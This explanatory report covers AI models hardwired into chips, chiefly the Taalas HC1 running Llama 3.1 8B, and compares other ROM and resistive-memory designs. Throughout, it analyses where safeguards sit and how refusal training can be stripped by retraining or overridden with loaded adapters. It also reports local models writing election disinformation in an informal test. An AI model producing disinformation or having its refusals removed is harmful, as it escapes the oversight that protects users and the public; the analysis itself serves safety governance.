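# AI models hardwired into chips and what happens to their safeguards

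## What a hardwired AI model is and where its safeguards sit

A hardwired AI model is a trained model whose weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, are built into the physical structure of a chip. The manufacturer sets the weights when it makes the chip, and nobody can change them afterwards. The chip can therefore run only that model, whereas an ordinary AI chip can load different ones. The best-known example is the HC1, which the Canadian start-up Taalas announced in February 2026. It holds Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta that dates from July 2024 (Willison, 2026, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*). The chip maker AMD finished buying Taalas on 17 November 2026, according to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*).

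Engineers want such chips because they are fast and use little power, but the usual ways of keeping AI models safe are not well suited to them. Sokhansanj (2025) observes in *Local AI Governance* that most safeguards and most regulation are based on the assumption that a company runs the model in a data centre, where it can watch how people use the model and correct it when something goes wrong.

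### Weights, tokens and memory

A language model learns by repeatedly adjusting its weights until it predicts text well. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) defines weights as the numerical parameters that fix a model's behaviour. Everything the model has learned in training is in those numbers, from French grammar to the tendency to refuse certain requests. The model has no separate list of rules. Llama 3.1 8B has eight billion weights, hence the "8B" in its name.

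Inference is the use of a finished model to produce output. The model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. To produce one token, the hardware passes the text so far through a stack of layers, multiplying by a different set of weights at each layer, and calculates a score for every possible next token. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, distinguish reading a prompt, when a chip can process all the tokens at once, from writing an answer, when it must produce them one at a time. The weights stay the same throughout, which makes it possible to hardwire them into a chip.

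The usual chip for this work, the graphics processing unit (GPU), keeps the weights in separate memory chips because the memory on the processor itself is far too small for a large model. For each layer, the GPU fetches the weights and multiplies by them. It has to read the whole model this way for every token, and its arithmetic units sit idle for much of that time. According to *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026), a model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each requires moving 140 gigabytes of weights per token, while all the other data comes to less than 1.4 gigabytes.

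Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, turn this into a simple upper limit on speed for a single user:

maximum tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

Nvidia's H200 GPU can read 4.8 terabytes per second. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so the limit is 300 tokens per second. Quantisation raises this limit by storing each weight in fewer bits, with some loss of precision. At 4 bits, the model takes up 4 gigabytes and the limit rises to 1,200. A flagship phone has much slower memory, so its limit with the same 4-bit model is about 19. Real speeds are lower because these calculations count only the weights. Quantisation reduces the amount of data moved, but *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026) notes that the weights still cross the memory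 channel at every step. Large providers reduce the problem by batching, which means fetching a weight once and applying it to many users' tokens, but someone running a model alone at home has no other users to batch with.

A chip with the weights built in does not have to fetch them from memory. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic, the chief executive of Taalas, describes the design as merging storage and computation, and reports 17,000 tokens per second for one user. By the formula above, a GPU would need about 68 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth to match that with a 4-bit version of the model, some fourteen times what the H200 offers. The speed is the company's own figure, for a model that it compressed to a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights. The HC1 can run only Llama 3.1 8B, as heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* confirms. Some of the chip has to stay rewritable,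 because a model stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed, and this store grows with the conversation. Patel and Singh put it at 537 megabytes for Llama 3 8B after about 4,000 tokens and at 17.2 gigabytes after 128,000, which is more than the 16-bit weights themselves take up. The HC1 also accepts adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust the behaviour of a fixed model.

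A chip like this can't run on its own. *Hardwired* reports that the HC1 comes on a PCI-Express card, a board that plugs into a slot in an ordinary computer. That computer, called the host, runs software that sends text to the chip and receives the output.

### Where a safeguard can sit

Suppose someone asks a model to write a social media post that gives voters the wrong election date. Safeguards in four places might stop them.

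Some of a model's safeguards are in its weights. After the main training, developers usually train a model further on human judgements of its answers, so that it learns to help with most requests and decline harmful ones. The part that teaches it to decline is called refusal training. This training only changes the weights, so every exact copy of the weights includes its effect. But refusal is a learned tendency, and a user can sometimes get round it with a cleverly worded prompt, called a jailbreak.

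Safeguards can also sit in the host software. The host can put a system prompt before the user's text, giving the model standing instructions, usually hidden from the user, about what it may discuss. The host can also run filters that check the user's request or the model's answer and substitute a refusal. These safeguards don't change the weights, and whoever controls the host can rewrite the system prompt or delete the filters in a minute.

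Some safeguards sit with the provider, the company that runs the model for other people. A provider sees requests from many users over weeks and can notice a pattern that no filter would catch in a single message. It can also cap the number of requests, close an account, update the model or withdraw it. Sokhansanj recalls that in February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported attempts by state-supported groups, including Russian and North Korean ones, to use GPT-4 for vulnerability research and for manipulating people into giving up access. If those groups had run a model on their own machines, the misuse might have gone unnoticed.

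The law constrains people and companies. The EU AI Act, for instance, requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to test them against deliberate attacks. A licence is a weaker legal tool. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that the models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway. They conclude that what people can technically do with the weights is the more pressing concern.

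| Where the safeguard sits | What it consists of | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the weights | Refusal training | Gemma 3, a Google model, declined to promote revolution in China when Sokhansanj ran it on a laptop | Anyone able to alter the weights or add to them |
| In the host software | System prompt, input and output filters | A filter blocks a request for a false election date before the model receives it | Whoever controls the host |
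| With the provider | Monitoring, rate limits, account bans, updates, withdrawal | Microsoft and OpenAI reported state-supported groups that had tried to misuse GPT-4 | The company running the service |
| In law | Statutory duties, liability, licence terms | The EU AI Act requires adversarial testing of models with systemic risk | Legislators, regulators, courts and licensors |

The Gemma example comes from an informal comparison that Sokhansanj made in May 2025 between models on commercial services and models running on a MacBook. The hosted models consistently refused to write election disinformation, except that Mistral's chatbot wrote it about an American election but refused for a French one. The local models mostly complied, sometimes calling the text hypothetical and adding a warning. When asked for potentially violent political content, the local models generally refused too, except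 for a variant of Alibaba's Qwen3 whose makers had deliberately removed its refusals.

So refusal training worked without a provider for one kind of request and largely failed for another. The comparison can't show how much of the hosted models' extra strictness came from filters and how much from better training, because the models differed as well as the places where they ran. Sokhansanj does not present it as a rigorous analysis. An outsider can see that a hosted service refused a request, but not whether a filter or the model's training caused the refusal. A model's good record as a hosted service is therefore weak evidence of how its weights will behave when they are built into a chip and run outside that service.

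### Three ways to run a model

In the most familiar arrangement, the developer serves the model from its own data centre. The user sends text over the network and gets text back, while the weights stay in the data centre. The developer is also the provider and controls the weights, the host and the service, so it can respond to a newly discovered weakness by changing whichever is quickest.

A user can also run an open-weight model on their own GPU. Open-weight means that anyone can download the weights, run them and modify them, but the training data and full code are not necessarily public. The downloaded file includes the refusal training, but the user controls the host, needs no provider, and can retrain the refusals away at little cost. The developer cannot take the model back. Sokhansanj describes a model that someone trained on a hateful section of the 4chan forum and posted on Hugging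 Face, the main public library of such models. Hugging Face soon removed it, but copies stayed available elsewhere. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release and puts the emphasis on safeguards before release.

The remaining case is the hardwired chip, which either a provider or a user can own. A provider can keep the chip in a data centre and sell access to it. Taalas started this way, offering its hardwired Llama through a chatbot demonstration and a programming interface that developers had to apply to use. AMD (2026) plans to build systems that combine the Taalas technology with its own Instinct GPUs, which would also suit data centres. A user can own the chip on a card in a computer or inside another product. The essay *AI baked into silicon* imagines hearing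 aids, blood pressure monitors and factory machines with built-in language models that don't need a network connection.

Hardwiring can also split the roles that one company fills when it serves its own model. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, Taalas turned it into a chip and ran the service, and a third company could buy such chips and build them into a product. The developer and the provider are then different companies, and the one that knows most about the model's weaknesses may have no contact with the people using it.

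### The claim that hardwiring removes the safeguards

A sweeping claim about these chips is that hardwiring a model removes both its refusal training and the software governance around it. Either part of this claim could be true without the other.

The refusal claim concerns the weights. The claim is that a model that declined harmful requests on a GPU will no longer do so when hardwired into a chip. For that to be true, either the process of turning the finished model into a chip would have to damage the refusals, or the owner would have to be able to override them later. Quantisation is an obvious possible cause of damage. Bajic concedes that the HC1's compression lowers quality compared with the same model on a GPU, but this doesn't show whether refusals suffer more than other behaviour, less, or about the same. Finding out would require giving both versions the same harmful requests and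 counting the refusals. Adapters are the obvious possible way to override refusals, and whether the owner could use them depends on who can load one.

The governance claim concerns the safeguards outside the weights: filters, monitoring, account bans, updates and withdrawal. *AI baked into silicon* makes this claim, listing "No central oversight. No usage logging. No ability to revoke access" and adding that the manufacturer cannot push an update. The essay does not make the refusal claim. It discusses how a skilled attacker might remove the guardrails by tampering with the chip's rewritable memory, which would be pointless if hardwiring had already removed them.

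Its list fits the devices it covers, which people own and can use offline. It may not fit a chip in a provider's data centre, where every request passes through a host that the provider controls. The word "update" also covers both a new filter, which changes software on the host, and a new set of weights, which changes the chip. The governance claim therefore has to be checked separately for each safeguard, on both hosted and owned chips.

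## How Taalas turns a trained model into a chip

Whether a model's refusals survive hardwiring depends partly on what happens to its weights as the model is turned into a chip. Taalas takes a finished model, stores its weights at lower precision and fits them into a mostly finished chip design. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, manufactures the chip, which then goes on a card for an ordinary server. Taalas keeps the details of its design secret. Much of what outsiders know comes from what two of its executives said in The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, published the day the company announced the HC1.

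### Choosing a model and compressing it

A customer has to choose a model that will still be worth running long after the chip arrives. Taalas has focused on open-weight models, which it can download. The Next Platform suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could order chips for their own models too. The two companies would have to share their weights with the chip's designer and manufacturer, because the weights determine part of the pattern on the chip.

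Paresh Kharya, Taalas's vice president of products, says that training a model costs about a hundred times as much as getting a customised chip for it in reasonable volumes. By that ratio, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $10 million to hardwire. The Next Platform suggests that orders of a few hundred thousand to a few million chips could make sense, because users are getting attached to particular models and major releases are coming further apart. It cites the complaints when OpenAI moved customers from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, which are evidence of attachment but not of slower releases. Llama 3.1 8B was 19 months old when Taalas announced the HC1.

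The next step is quantisation. In the usual 16-bit format, a weight can have any of 65,536 values. The HC1's 3-bit weights can have only 8 values, and its 6-bit weights can have 64. A common method is to take a small group of weights, space the permitted values evenly between the lowest and highest weights, and round each weight to the nearest permitted value. Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.4 to 0.3. With 3 bits, the permitted values are 0.1 apart, so a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.1. With 6 bits, they are about 0.011 apart and the same weight becomes 0.133, an error about a tenth as large. Eight billion weights take up 6 gigabytes at 6 bits and 3 gigabytes at 3 bits, so the HC1's mixture must take up an amount in between. Taalas has not disclosed which weights are stored at 6 bits.

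The model on the chip is therefore only a close approximation of the one Meta released. Taalas may also train the model further at this stage. In a forum thread about the Taalas chatbot, *chat jimmy a nearly instantaneous ai chatbot*, one participant described a patent on fine-tuning a model to compensate for errors in dense, noisy memory, and attributed it to Taalas. Another replied that the patent might just be a roundabout description of quantisation. Neither the attribution nor any link to the HC1 is confirmed. A safety tester would still want to ask Taalas about it, because fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in ways that rounding would not.

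### Writing the weights into metal

A chip has transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, at the bottom and many layers of metal wiring on top. To make each layer, the factory shines light through a patterned plate called a mask, and the pattern determines where the material goes. Mask ROM is read-only memory that gets its contents from these patterns. In the simplest version, each transistor represents one bit, and the circuit reads a 1 where the mask puts a connection and a 0 where it leaves a gap. Software can't add or remove connections after the chip is made, so nothing the owner runs on the host computer can rewrite the weights.

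Only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). The Next Platform reports that both are metal layers. Taalas can therefore reuse most of its masks, which are a major part of a new chip's cost. Chip makers used the same idea in the 1980s, when they produced large numbers of identical base chips and customised them for different buyers by adding a few layers of wiring.

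Reusing the design also limits which models will fit. New wiring can change the values of the weights, but not the number of memory cells or the amount of SRAM, the rewritable memory. A retrained version of Llama 3.1 8B should fit because it has the same number of weights in the same arrangement, but a model with 20 billion weights would not. *AMD macht ernst* (2026) reports Bajic's claim that Taalas can turn any AI model into custom silicon. That may be true, but a model with a very different structure would presumably need a new base design, which takes longer than changing two layers.

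### The one-transistor claim

Bajic told The Next Platform that Taalas can store four bits and do the related multiplication "with a single transistor". He called this a clever trick that the company did not want to broadcast, and said the circuit is fully digital. If it is, software can reproduce the chip's arithmetic exactly, so a tester can examine the compressed model before TSMC makes any chips. An analogue circuit would be harder to test in advance because its results vary slightly from chip to chip.

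Engineers discussing the chip online have suggested how the technique might work, based on two international patent applications they attribute to Taalas. One is for an accelerator that encodes a model's parameters, and the other is for a dense form of mask ROM. Taalas has not confirmed their hypothesis, which draws on the applications' abstracts and, for the finer details, on an AI tool's summary of the full texts.

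A 4-bit weight can have only 16 values. When an input number arrives, a few shared multipliers calculate its product with each of those values and put the results on 16 wires. Each weight then needs only a transistor to let the signal through and a connection to the right wire, which the changeable metal layers can provide, instead of its own multiplier. For example, if the 16 values are the whole numbers from 0 to 15 and the input is 3, the wires carry 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 45, and a weight of 5 connects to the wire that carries 15.

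This saves a lot of work because the model uses each input many times. Many of the weight grids in Llama 3.1 8B are 4,096 by 4,096, so each input number has to be multiplied by 4,096 weights. With the wires in place, the chip does 16 multiplications and then makes 4,096 selections. With 8-bit weights it would need 256 wires, which may be one reason Taalas compresses its models so heavily.

Some details are hard to reconcile with the one-transistor figure. A product such as 45 has several binary digits, and a single transistor passes one signal at a time, so the digits would probably have to arrive one after another. The figure also leaves out the circuitry needed to add up thousands of products for each output. Bajic spoke of four bits, whereas the HC1's weights have three or six. A 6-bit weight might occupy two cells, but that is a guess.

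The HC1 has 53 billion transistors for 8 billion weights, or 6.6 per weight. That is enough for one transistor per weight plus adders and SRAM. Under a different proposal, the chip would take advantage of the weights being only 3 bits each. Four such weights can form only 330 combinations if their order doesn't matter, so the chip could contain each combination once per grid and route the inputs to it. Its proponent estimates that this would take about five transistors per weight, which also fits the HC1's total, so the transistor count doesn't show which proposal is right.

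### The part that stays rewritable

Taalas pairs the mask ROM with SRAM, which Kharya says holds the key-value cache (the model's store of intermediate results) and adaptations such as fine-tuning.

The HC1's transistor count limits how long a conversation can be. SRAM normally takes six transistors per bit, so even if all 53 billion transistors on the chip were SRAM, they would hold only about 1.1 gigabytes. The cache for a conversation of 128,000 tokens, the most that Llama 3.1 supports, takes 17.2 gigabytes at 16 bits, or 4.3 if compressed to 4 bits. The HC1 therefore can't hold a conversation that long on the chip, and its actual capacity must be far below 1.1 gigabytes because much of the chip is ROM. A system prompt takes up the same memory, which means long safety instructions leave less room for the user's text.

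Adapters also have to fit in the SRAM. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves a grid of weights W unchanged and adds a correction made from two much smaller grids, A and B:

output = Wx + B(Ax)

Here x is the list of input numbers. The hardwired part of the chip can calculate Wx while the circuits around the SRAM calculate B(Ax), and the chip adds the results. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 16, meaning that A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, contains 131,072, or 0.8% as many. So an owner who can load an adapter can change how the model behaves, including what it refuses, without changing the weights in the ROM.

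### What the two months include

Taalas says the turnaround takes about two months, but reports disagree about what this covers. The Next Platform counts from receiving the weights to having working cards. SiliconANGLE gives two months as the "tape-out time". Tape-out is the point at which a company sends a finished design for manufacture, so manufacturing would take additional time. *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) applies the figure to making the new chip.

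Two months for the whole process would be fast, but it's plausible if TSMC can do most of the work beforehand. One of the patent applications reportedly describes storing the model in the top metal layers. If the HC1 works this way, TSMC could keep partly finished chips in stock and add the last layers when an order comes in. The Next Platform mentions a special workflow that Taalas developed with TSMC but does not explain it.

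The difference matters to anyone who may need to replace a faulty model. Even the shorter figure, two months, covers only the time needed to get new weights onto new cards. The developer first has to find the flaw, retrain the model and retest it, and someone then has to swap the cards.

### How fast the HC1 is, and who measured it

TSMC makes the HC1 with its 6-nanometre process. The chip measures 815 square millimetres, which The Next Platform notes is close to the largest size that current lithography machines can make in one piece. Bajic says one card uses about 200 watts and a server with ten cards uses 2,500 watts.

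With 16-bit weights, the memory limit holds Nvidia's H200 to about 300 tokens per second for one user. The HC1's claimed speed is 17,000 tokens per second, or one every 59 microseconds. *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* reports Taalas's statement that this was almost nine times the speed of Cerebras, a rival maker of inference chips, at the time.

In February, Taalas also claimed that the HC1 was 73 times as fast as an H200 and used a tenth of the power, according to SiliconANGLE. The speed ratio implies that the H200 produced about 233 tokens per second, which is close to its limit for one user with 16-bit weights. The HC1 would be only about 14 times as fast as an H200 running 4-bit weights at its limit. The power ratio implies that the H200 drew 2,000 watts, ten times the HC1's 200, but Nvidia rates an H200 at no more than 700. Taalas may have been comparing whole servers.

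A comparison based on one user also favours the HC1, because it leaves out batching. With batching, a GPU's memory limit becomes:

total tokens per second ≈ number of users × memory bandwidth ÷ (size of the weights + number of users × size of each cache)

When conversations are very short, the caches hardly matter, and an H200 with 57 users could in theory produce about 17,000 tokens per second, or 300 per user. An HC1 serving the same 57 people in turn would give each about the same speed on less than a third of the power. Longer conversations slow the GPU. At about 4,000 tokens per conversation, each user's cache takes up 537 megabytes, and the H200 can't exceed about 8,900 tokens per second in total, however many users it serves. The HC1 could fit at most two such caches, stored at 16 bits, in its SRAM.

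So the gain in speed is greatest when a person or machine has a chip to itself, and in that case there may be no provider watching. The HC1 is not yet suited to most such uses. CNX Software first considered robots as a use for it in *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026), but dropped the idea because Taalas designed the chip for 2.5-kilowatt servers.

If the company's figures are right, a ten-card server at full load uses about 0.015 joules per token, including the power for the host. A million tokens would take about 4 watt-hours, roughly what a 10-watt light bulb uses in 25 minutes. Someone who wants to generate a huge amount of text, whether for ordinary use or misuse, would therefore need very little electricity.

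Nobody outside Taalas appears to have measured the HC1. The Next Platform presents its speed beside results from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, but notes that Taalas ran the HC1 tests itself. Taalas also ran the comparison's Nvidia B200 GPU test. CNX Software tried the public chatbot and typically saw 15,000 to 16,000 tokens per second. When asked for a 100-page book on the meaning of life, the chatbot produced a 14-chapter outline in 0.064 seconds, or about 1,000 tokens at the displayed speed. These numbers come from the demonstration's own counter, and while they show that the service is extremely fast, they don't verify its exact speed or power use.

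| Figure | Value | Origin | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed for one user | About 17,000 tokens per second | Taalas's own tests | CNX Software saw 15,000 to 16,000 on the demonstration's counter |
| Speed compared with an H200 | 73 times | Taalas | Consistent with the memory limit at 16 bits |
| Power per card | About 200 watts | Bajic | None reported |
| Size and transistor count | 815 mm² and 53 billion | Technical details published at launch | None reported |
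| Turnaround for a new model | About two months | Taalas | None reported, and accounts differ on what it covers |

### Larger models

Eight billion weights is small for a language model. The HC1 is already close to the maximum size for a single chip, so to fit a larger model, Taalas has to pack the weights more densely or divide the model among several chips. It plans to do both. Kharya says the next generation will hold up to 20 billion weights per chip, which would take two and a half times the density in the same area.

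Taalas intends to split a model across cards using pipeline parallelism. The first card holds the first few layers and passes its results to the second card, which holds the next few, and so on. Little data moves between cards. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, each card passes 4,096 numbers to the next for every token, or about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits. At 17,000 tokens per second, that is 139 megabytes per second, which an ordinary PCI-Express slot can handle easily.

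The table gives the smallest number of chips that could hold the weights of some larger models, found by dividing each model's parameter count by 8 billion for the HC1 and by 20 billion for its successor.

| Model | Weights | HC1 chips | Chips at 20 billion each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 9 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 51 | 21 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 84 | 34 |
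| A model with a trillion weights | 1,000 billion | 125 | 50 |

Each chip in such a set holds a different part of the model, so each needs its own version of the two changeable layers. Hardwiring DeepSeek R1, a large open-weight model from China, would therefore take 34 different chips. Retraining usually changes weights throughout a model, so correcting R1 this way might require replacing all 34.

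Taalas has published a comparison of its cards and the B200 on DeepSeek R1. The Next Platform guesses that running the model took around 35 Taalas cards. But 35 HC1 chips hold only 280 billion weights, less than half of the model. If the guess is right, the result must be a projection for the denser chip, which Taalas had not yet released.

DeepSeek R1 also benefits less from hardwiring than its size suggests. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights for each token, about 37 billion of the 671 billion. A GPU system can skip reading the rest, but a hardwired version needs silicon for every weight, and most of that silicon is idle for any given token. Many of the largest current models have this structure, so the advantage Taalas reports for Llama 3.1 8B, which uses all its weights for every token, may not fully carry over to them.

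Reports differ on what Taalas planned to release in 2026. The Next Platform expected a 20-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on a single chip by summer. By the end of the year, it expected a much larger model, possibly Llama or DeepSeek, running across several cards under the name HC2. SiliconANGLE describes the HC2 as a chip for models of about 20 billion weights. Both may be describing the same hardware, since a set of 20-billion-weight chips could run the larger model. But Meta released Llama 3.1 only in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, so the summer model would have had to be a modified version or a different model.

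Coverage of the company's sale gives no sign that either product has reached customers. When AMD announced the deal in August, *AMD macht ernst* described the existing chip as running a small version of Llama 3.1, and SiliconANGLE described the HC2 only by what it "targets". In November, *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* mentioned no chip except the HC1. The summer date seems to have passed without a launch, though Taalas could have made test chips without announcing them.

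### AMD's purchase

Taalas had 25 employees and had spent $30 million on development when it announced the HC1, according to The Next Platform. Bajic founded the company in 2023 with his wife, Lejla Bajic, and Drago Ignjatovic. All three had previously worked at Tenstorrent, another AI chip company. *AMD macht ernst* puts Taalas's total funding at $219 million, including $169 million received in February 2026.

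AMD announced on 6 August 2026 that it had agreed to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval, and completed the purchase on 17 November. Neither announcement included a price. 박, citing the quarterly report AMD filed in November, puts the value at about $2.9 billion in cash and stock. Up to about $1.4 billion of this depends on conditions that the article does not specify, so AMD has committed to pay about $1.5 billion, nearly seven times what investors had put into the company. The price shows that AMD takes the technology seriously, but it doesn't confirm the performance figures, because AMD has not published any tests of its own.

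AMD does not intend the hardwired chips to replace its Instinct GPUs. *AMD macht ernst* reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July that GPUs would remain most of the AI chip market because they are flexible. A combined system could run a popular model on hardwired chips and everything else on GPUs. DQ Channels' *AMD acquires Taalas to sharpen its AI inference edge* adds that AMD wants to develop its processors, accelerators and software together. It also mentions EPYC server processors, the ROCm software platform and Helios, a system that fills a data-centre rack.

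These are all data-centre products, but AMD has not promised to keep the hardwired chips in data centres. It also has not said when the first product will appear (*AMD-Aktie*, 2026) or which accelerators will use the technology.

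## Other chip designs and how much of the model each leaves changeable

When a developer finds a flaw in the HC1's base weights, it can try to compensate with an adapter or order new chips. Engineers have proposed other designs, ranging from a chip with nothing that can be rewritten to one that can load a whole new set of weights. This section describes them in that order. Only the HC1 has been reported as a working chip.

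### A circuit for every weight

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) proposes a chip with no memory. Each weight becomes a small circuit that can multiply only by that weight. In binary, multiplying or dividing by 2, 4 or 8 shifts the digits along, as multiplying by ten does in decimal. A shift needs no logic on a chip, because the designer connects each wire a few places over.

A weight of 0.375, for example, is 1/4 + 1/8, so the circuit shifts the input by two places, shifts another copy by three places, and adds the results. If the input is 40, it adds 10 and 5 to get 15. Li estimates that this takes 16 logic gates, compared with 250 for a multiplier that accepts any weight. Subtraction can save more gates. A weight of 7 needs three copies of the input when computed as 4 + 2 + 1, but only two when computed as 8 − 1.

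The design also leaves out weights very close to zero, which Li estimates make up 15 to 25% of a typical compressed model. Removing them could affect refusals as well as ordinary answers, and Li had not yet run accuracy benchmarks on the reduced model.

The host does everything that involves changing data. It stores the conversation, works out how each token relates to earlier ones, and picks the next token. Intermediate results pass between host and chip at every layer, so whoever controls the host could in principle adjust them. But correcting a weight means replacing the chip. Li compares the chips to 1980s game cartridges and suggests putting them on small plug-in cards.

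Li tested the idea on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure. A single artificial neuron with 64 fixed weights took up 788 of the FPGA's logic units, compared with 1,425 for one with general multipliers. But a small network with 16,384 fixed weights needed 15 times as many units as the conventional version and did not fit on the chip. The conventional version can reuse one multiplier for many weights, while the hardwired one needs a circuit for each.

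This casts doubt on Li's estimate that TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, would fit on a 520-square-millimetre chip costing $52. The estimate gives each weight the area of four bits of ROM, but elsewhere in the paper Li counts 243 gates for multiplying by a weight and adding the result to a running total. At that rate, TinyLlama would need about 267 billion gates, five times the number of transistors on the HC1, and each gate takes several transistors. By Li's arithmetic, the ROM bits alone would take up 528 square millimetres, more than the whole chip.

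### Weights in the path of the wires

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from this problem of size in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*. They want to hardwire GPT-oss 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights, most of them stored in 4 bits. They calculate that a separate multiplying circuit for every weight would cover 176,000 square millimetres, more than 200 times the area of the HC1. The model would need more than 200 different chips, and the masks alone would cost $6 billion.

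Like the technique engineers have suggested for the HC1, their solution relies on a 4-bit weight having only 16 possible values. To calculate one output, a typical layer of GPT-oss multiplies 2,880 inputs by 2,880 weights and adds the products. Many of those weights are equal, so the chip can add the inputs that share a weight and multiply the total once. If the inputs are 3, 5, 2 and 4 and their weights are 2, 7, 2 and 7, the chip calculates 2 × (3 + 2) + 7 × (5 + 4) = 73, with two multiplications instead of four. For all 2,880 inputs, it needs 16 multiplications instead of 2,880.

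A wire carries each input to the group for its weight, and only the wire's path records that weight. The transistors underneath are the same for any model of the same shape. In a test layout, this design took up 0.95 times the area of the SRAM needed to store the same weights, compared with 14.3 times for separate multiplying circuits.

It also makes the masks cheaper. The wires that encode the weights are all in four upper metal layers, where they can be wide enough for an older, cheaper printing process. The finest layers lower down need extreme ultraviolet light, and masks for it cost five to eight times as much as ordinary ones. Because those layers don't depend on the weights, the system's 16 chips can share 60 of their 70 masks. Liu and colleagues estimate that sharing cuts the cost of the masks from $480 million to $65 million.

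They completed a chip layout in software and simulated the system, but did not build it. In the simulation, the system produced 249,960 tokens per second in total, with up to 216 conversations running at once, and used 6.9 kilowatts.

A small part of the model, the embedding table, stays rewritable in memory beside each chip. The table converts each token into the numbers that the first layer works on. Editing it would change how the model reads a given word in every context, so it is a crude way to correct a refusal. The design has no adapters, though Liu and colleagues list them as future work. Correcting the other weights would require new chips, which would cost an estimated $44.3 million, compared with $184 million for the first version.

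### Fixed weights with room for an adapter

Several designs for phones and other small devices work like the HC1, with base weights in ROM and adapters in rewritable memory. In *ROMA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reason that a finished base model is stable enough for ROM, while adapters can handle new data. They report that their design could hold a Llama model with 3 billion weights at 4 bits each, or 8 billion at 2 bits each, and produce more than 20,000 tokens per second without external memory. The 2-bit model would be a rougher copy of the original than the one on the HC1.

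Other designs use models trained from the start with only three weight values, −1, 0 and +1, so the chip subtracts, ignores or adds each input instead of multiplying. *BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) fits two such weights into each transistor and adds adapters for new tasks. *TOM* (2026) also keeps adapters in SRAM, and suggests limiting their weights to three values to save space. A developer could send out an adapter to correct how the model refuses requests, if an adapter can fix the fault.

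Pai's review of this field in *Ankhdjet* (2026) lists BitROM as a layout and TOM as a simulation, neither of which has been made into a chip. *From LLM to Silicon* (2026) gives an even higher speed for Llama 3.1 8B in ROM, 29,809 tokens per second at 51 watts, but these figures come from an analytical model of a 3-nanometre chip.

Pai's own project is closer to manufacture. It is open-source software that converts a three-valued model into a mask pattern for an old 130-nanometre process, whose design rules are public. Pai prepared small demonstration chips for a shared production run in 2026 and expects them back in 2027. The software converts only models already in three-valued form. When Pai rounded the higher-precision version of one such model, 32 million of its 2.08 billion weights differed from those in the developer's official three-valued release. Anyone who tested the official release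 would therefore have tested a slightly different model from the one on the chip.

### Base weights that can be rewritten

*CHIPSMORE* (Chong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the base weights in resistive RAM, memory that keeps its contents without power. Each cell stores a weight as a resistance. The chip applies the input as a voltage, and the resistance determines how much current flows, which performs the multiplication. Currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. SRAM beside these cells holds adapters.

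Resistive RAM is rewritable, but each write takes a lot of energy and the cells eventually wear out. Li gives a lifetime of between a million and a billion writes. A developer who replaced the weights every month would never get near that limit, but a cell holding temporary data, rewritten for every token at 2,000 tokens per second, would reach a million writes in just over eight minutes. Chong and colleagues therefore keep temporary data elsewhere and intend the base weights to stay as they are, though the hardware would allow a developer to correct them without making a new chip. The stored values can also drift, according to Li, so a chip may need recalibrating to keep behaving like the model its developer tested.

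The team simulated the design for a 7-nanometre process. Running Mistral 7B, a French open-weight model, it was up to 2.38 times as fast as Nvidia's H100 GPU and 27 times as energy-efficient. Adapters slowed it down in long conversations because they took up SRAM that would otherwise have stored intermediate results. With 4,096 tokens each of input and output, Mistral 7B ran at 71% of its normal speed for a single user and 95% for four users. If a safety correction came as an adapter, an operator serving one user at a time would have a reason to remove it.

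### Fixed architecture, loadable weights

Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, describe a design from their company, Exstill, that fixes only the model's architecture (the number of layers, the size of each grid of weights and the order of the calculations). The weights load into memory on the chip. To correct a fault in the model, the developer retrains it and loads the new weights, as it would on a GPU. A model with a different architecture needs a new chip.

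The company has trained versions of its model for four jobs, one of which is checking prompts and replies for harmful content. An operator could therefore use the chip as a filter for another model and update the filter when users find a way around it.

Exstill has not made the chip, so its speed and energy figures are estimates from detailed circuit simulations. For a model with 1.7 billion weights, it estimates that a 526-square-millimetre chip drawing 125 watts would generate 19,921 tokens per second for each of twelve users. The company measured a similar model on Nvidia's B300 GPU with the same number of users, and calculates that its chip would be 110 times as fast and use 690 times less energy per token. It expects better-tuned GPU software to roughly halve both ratios.

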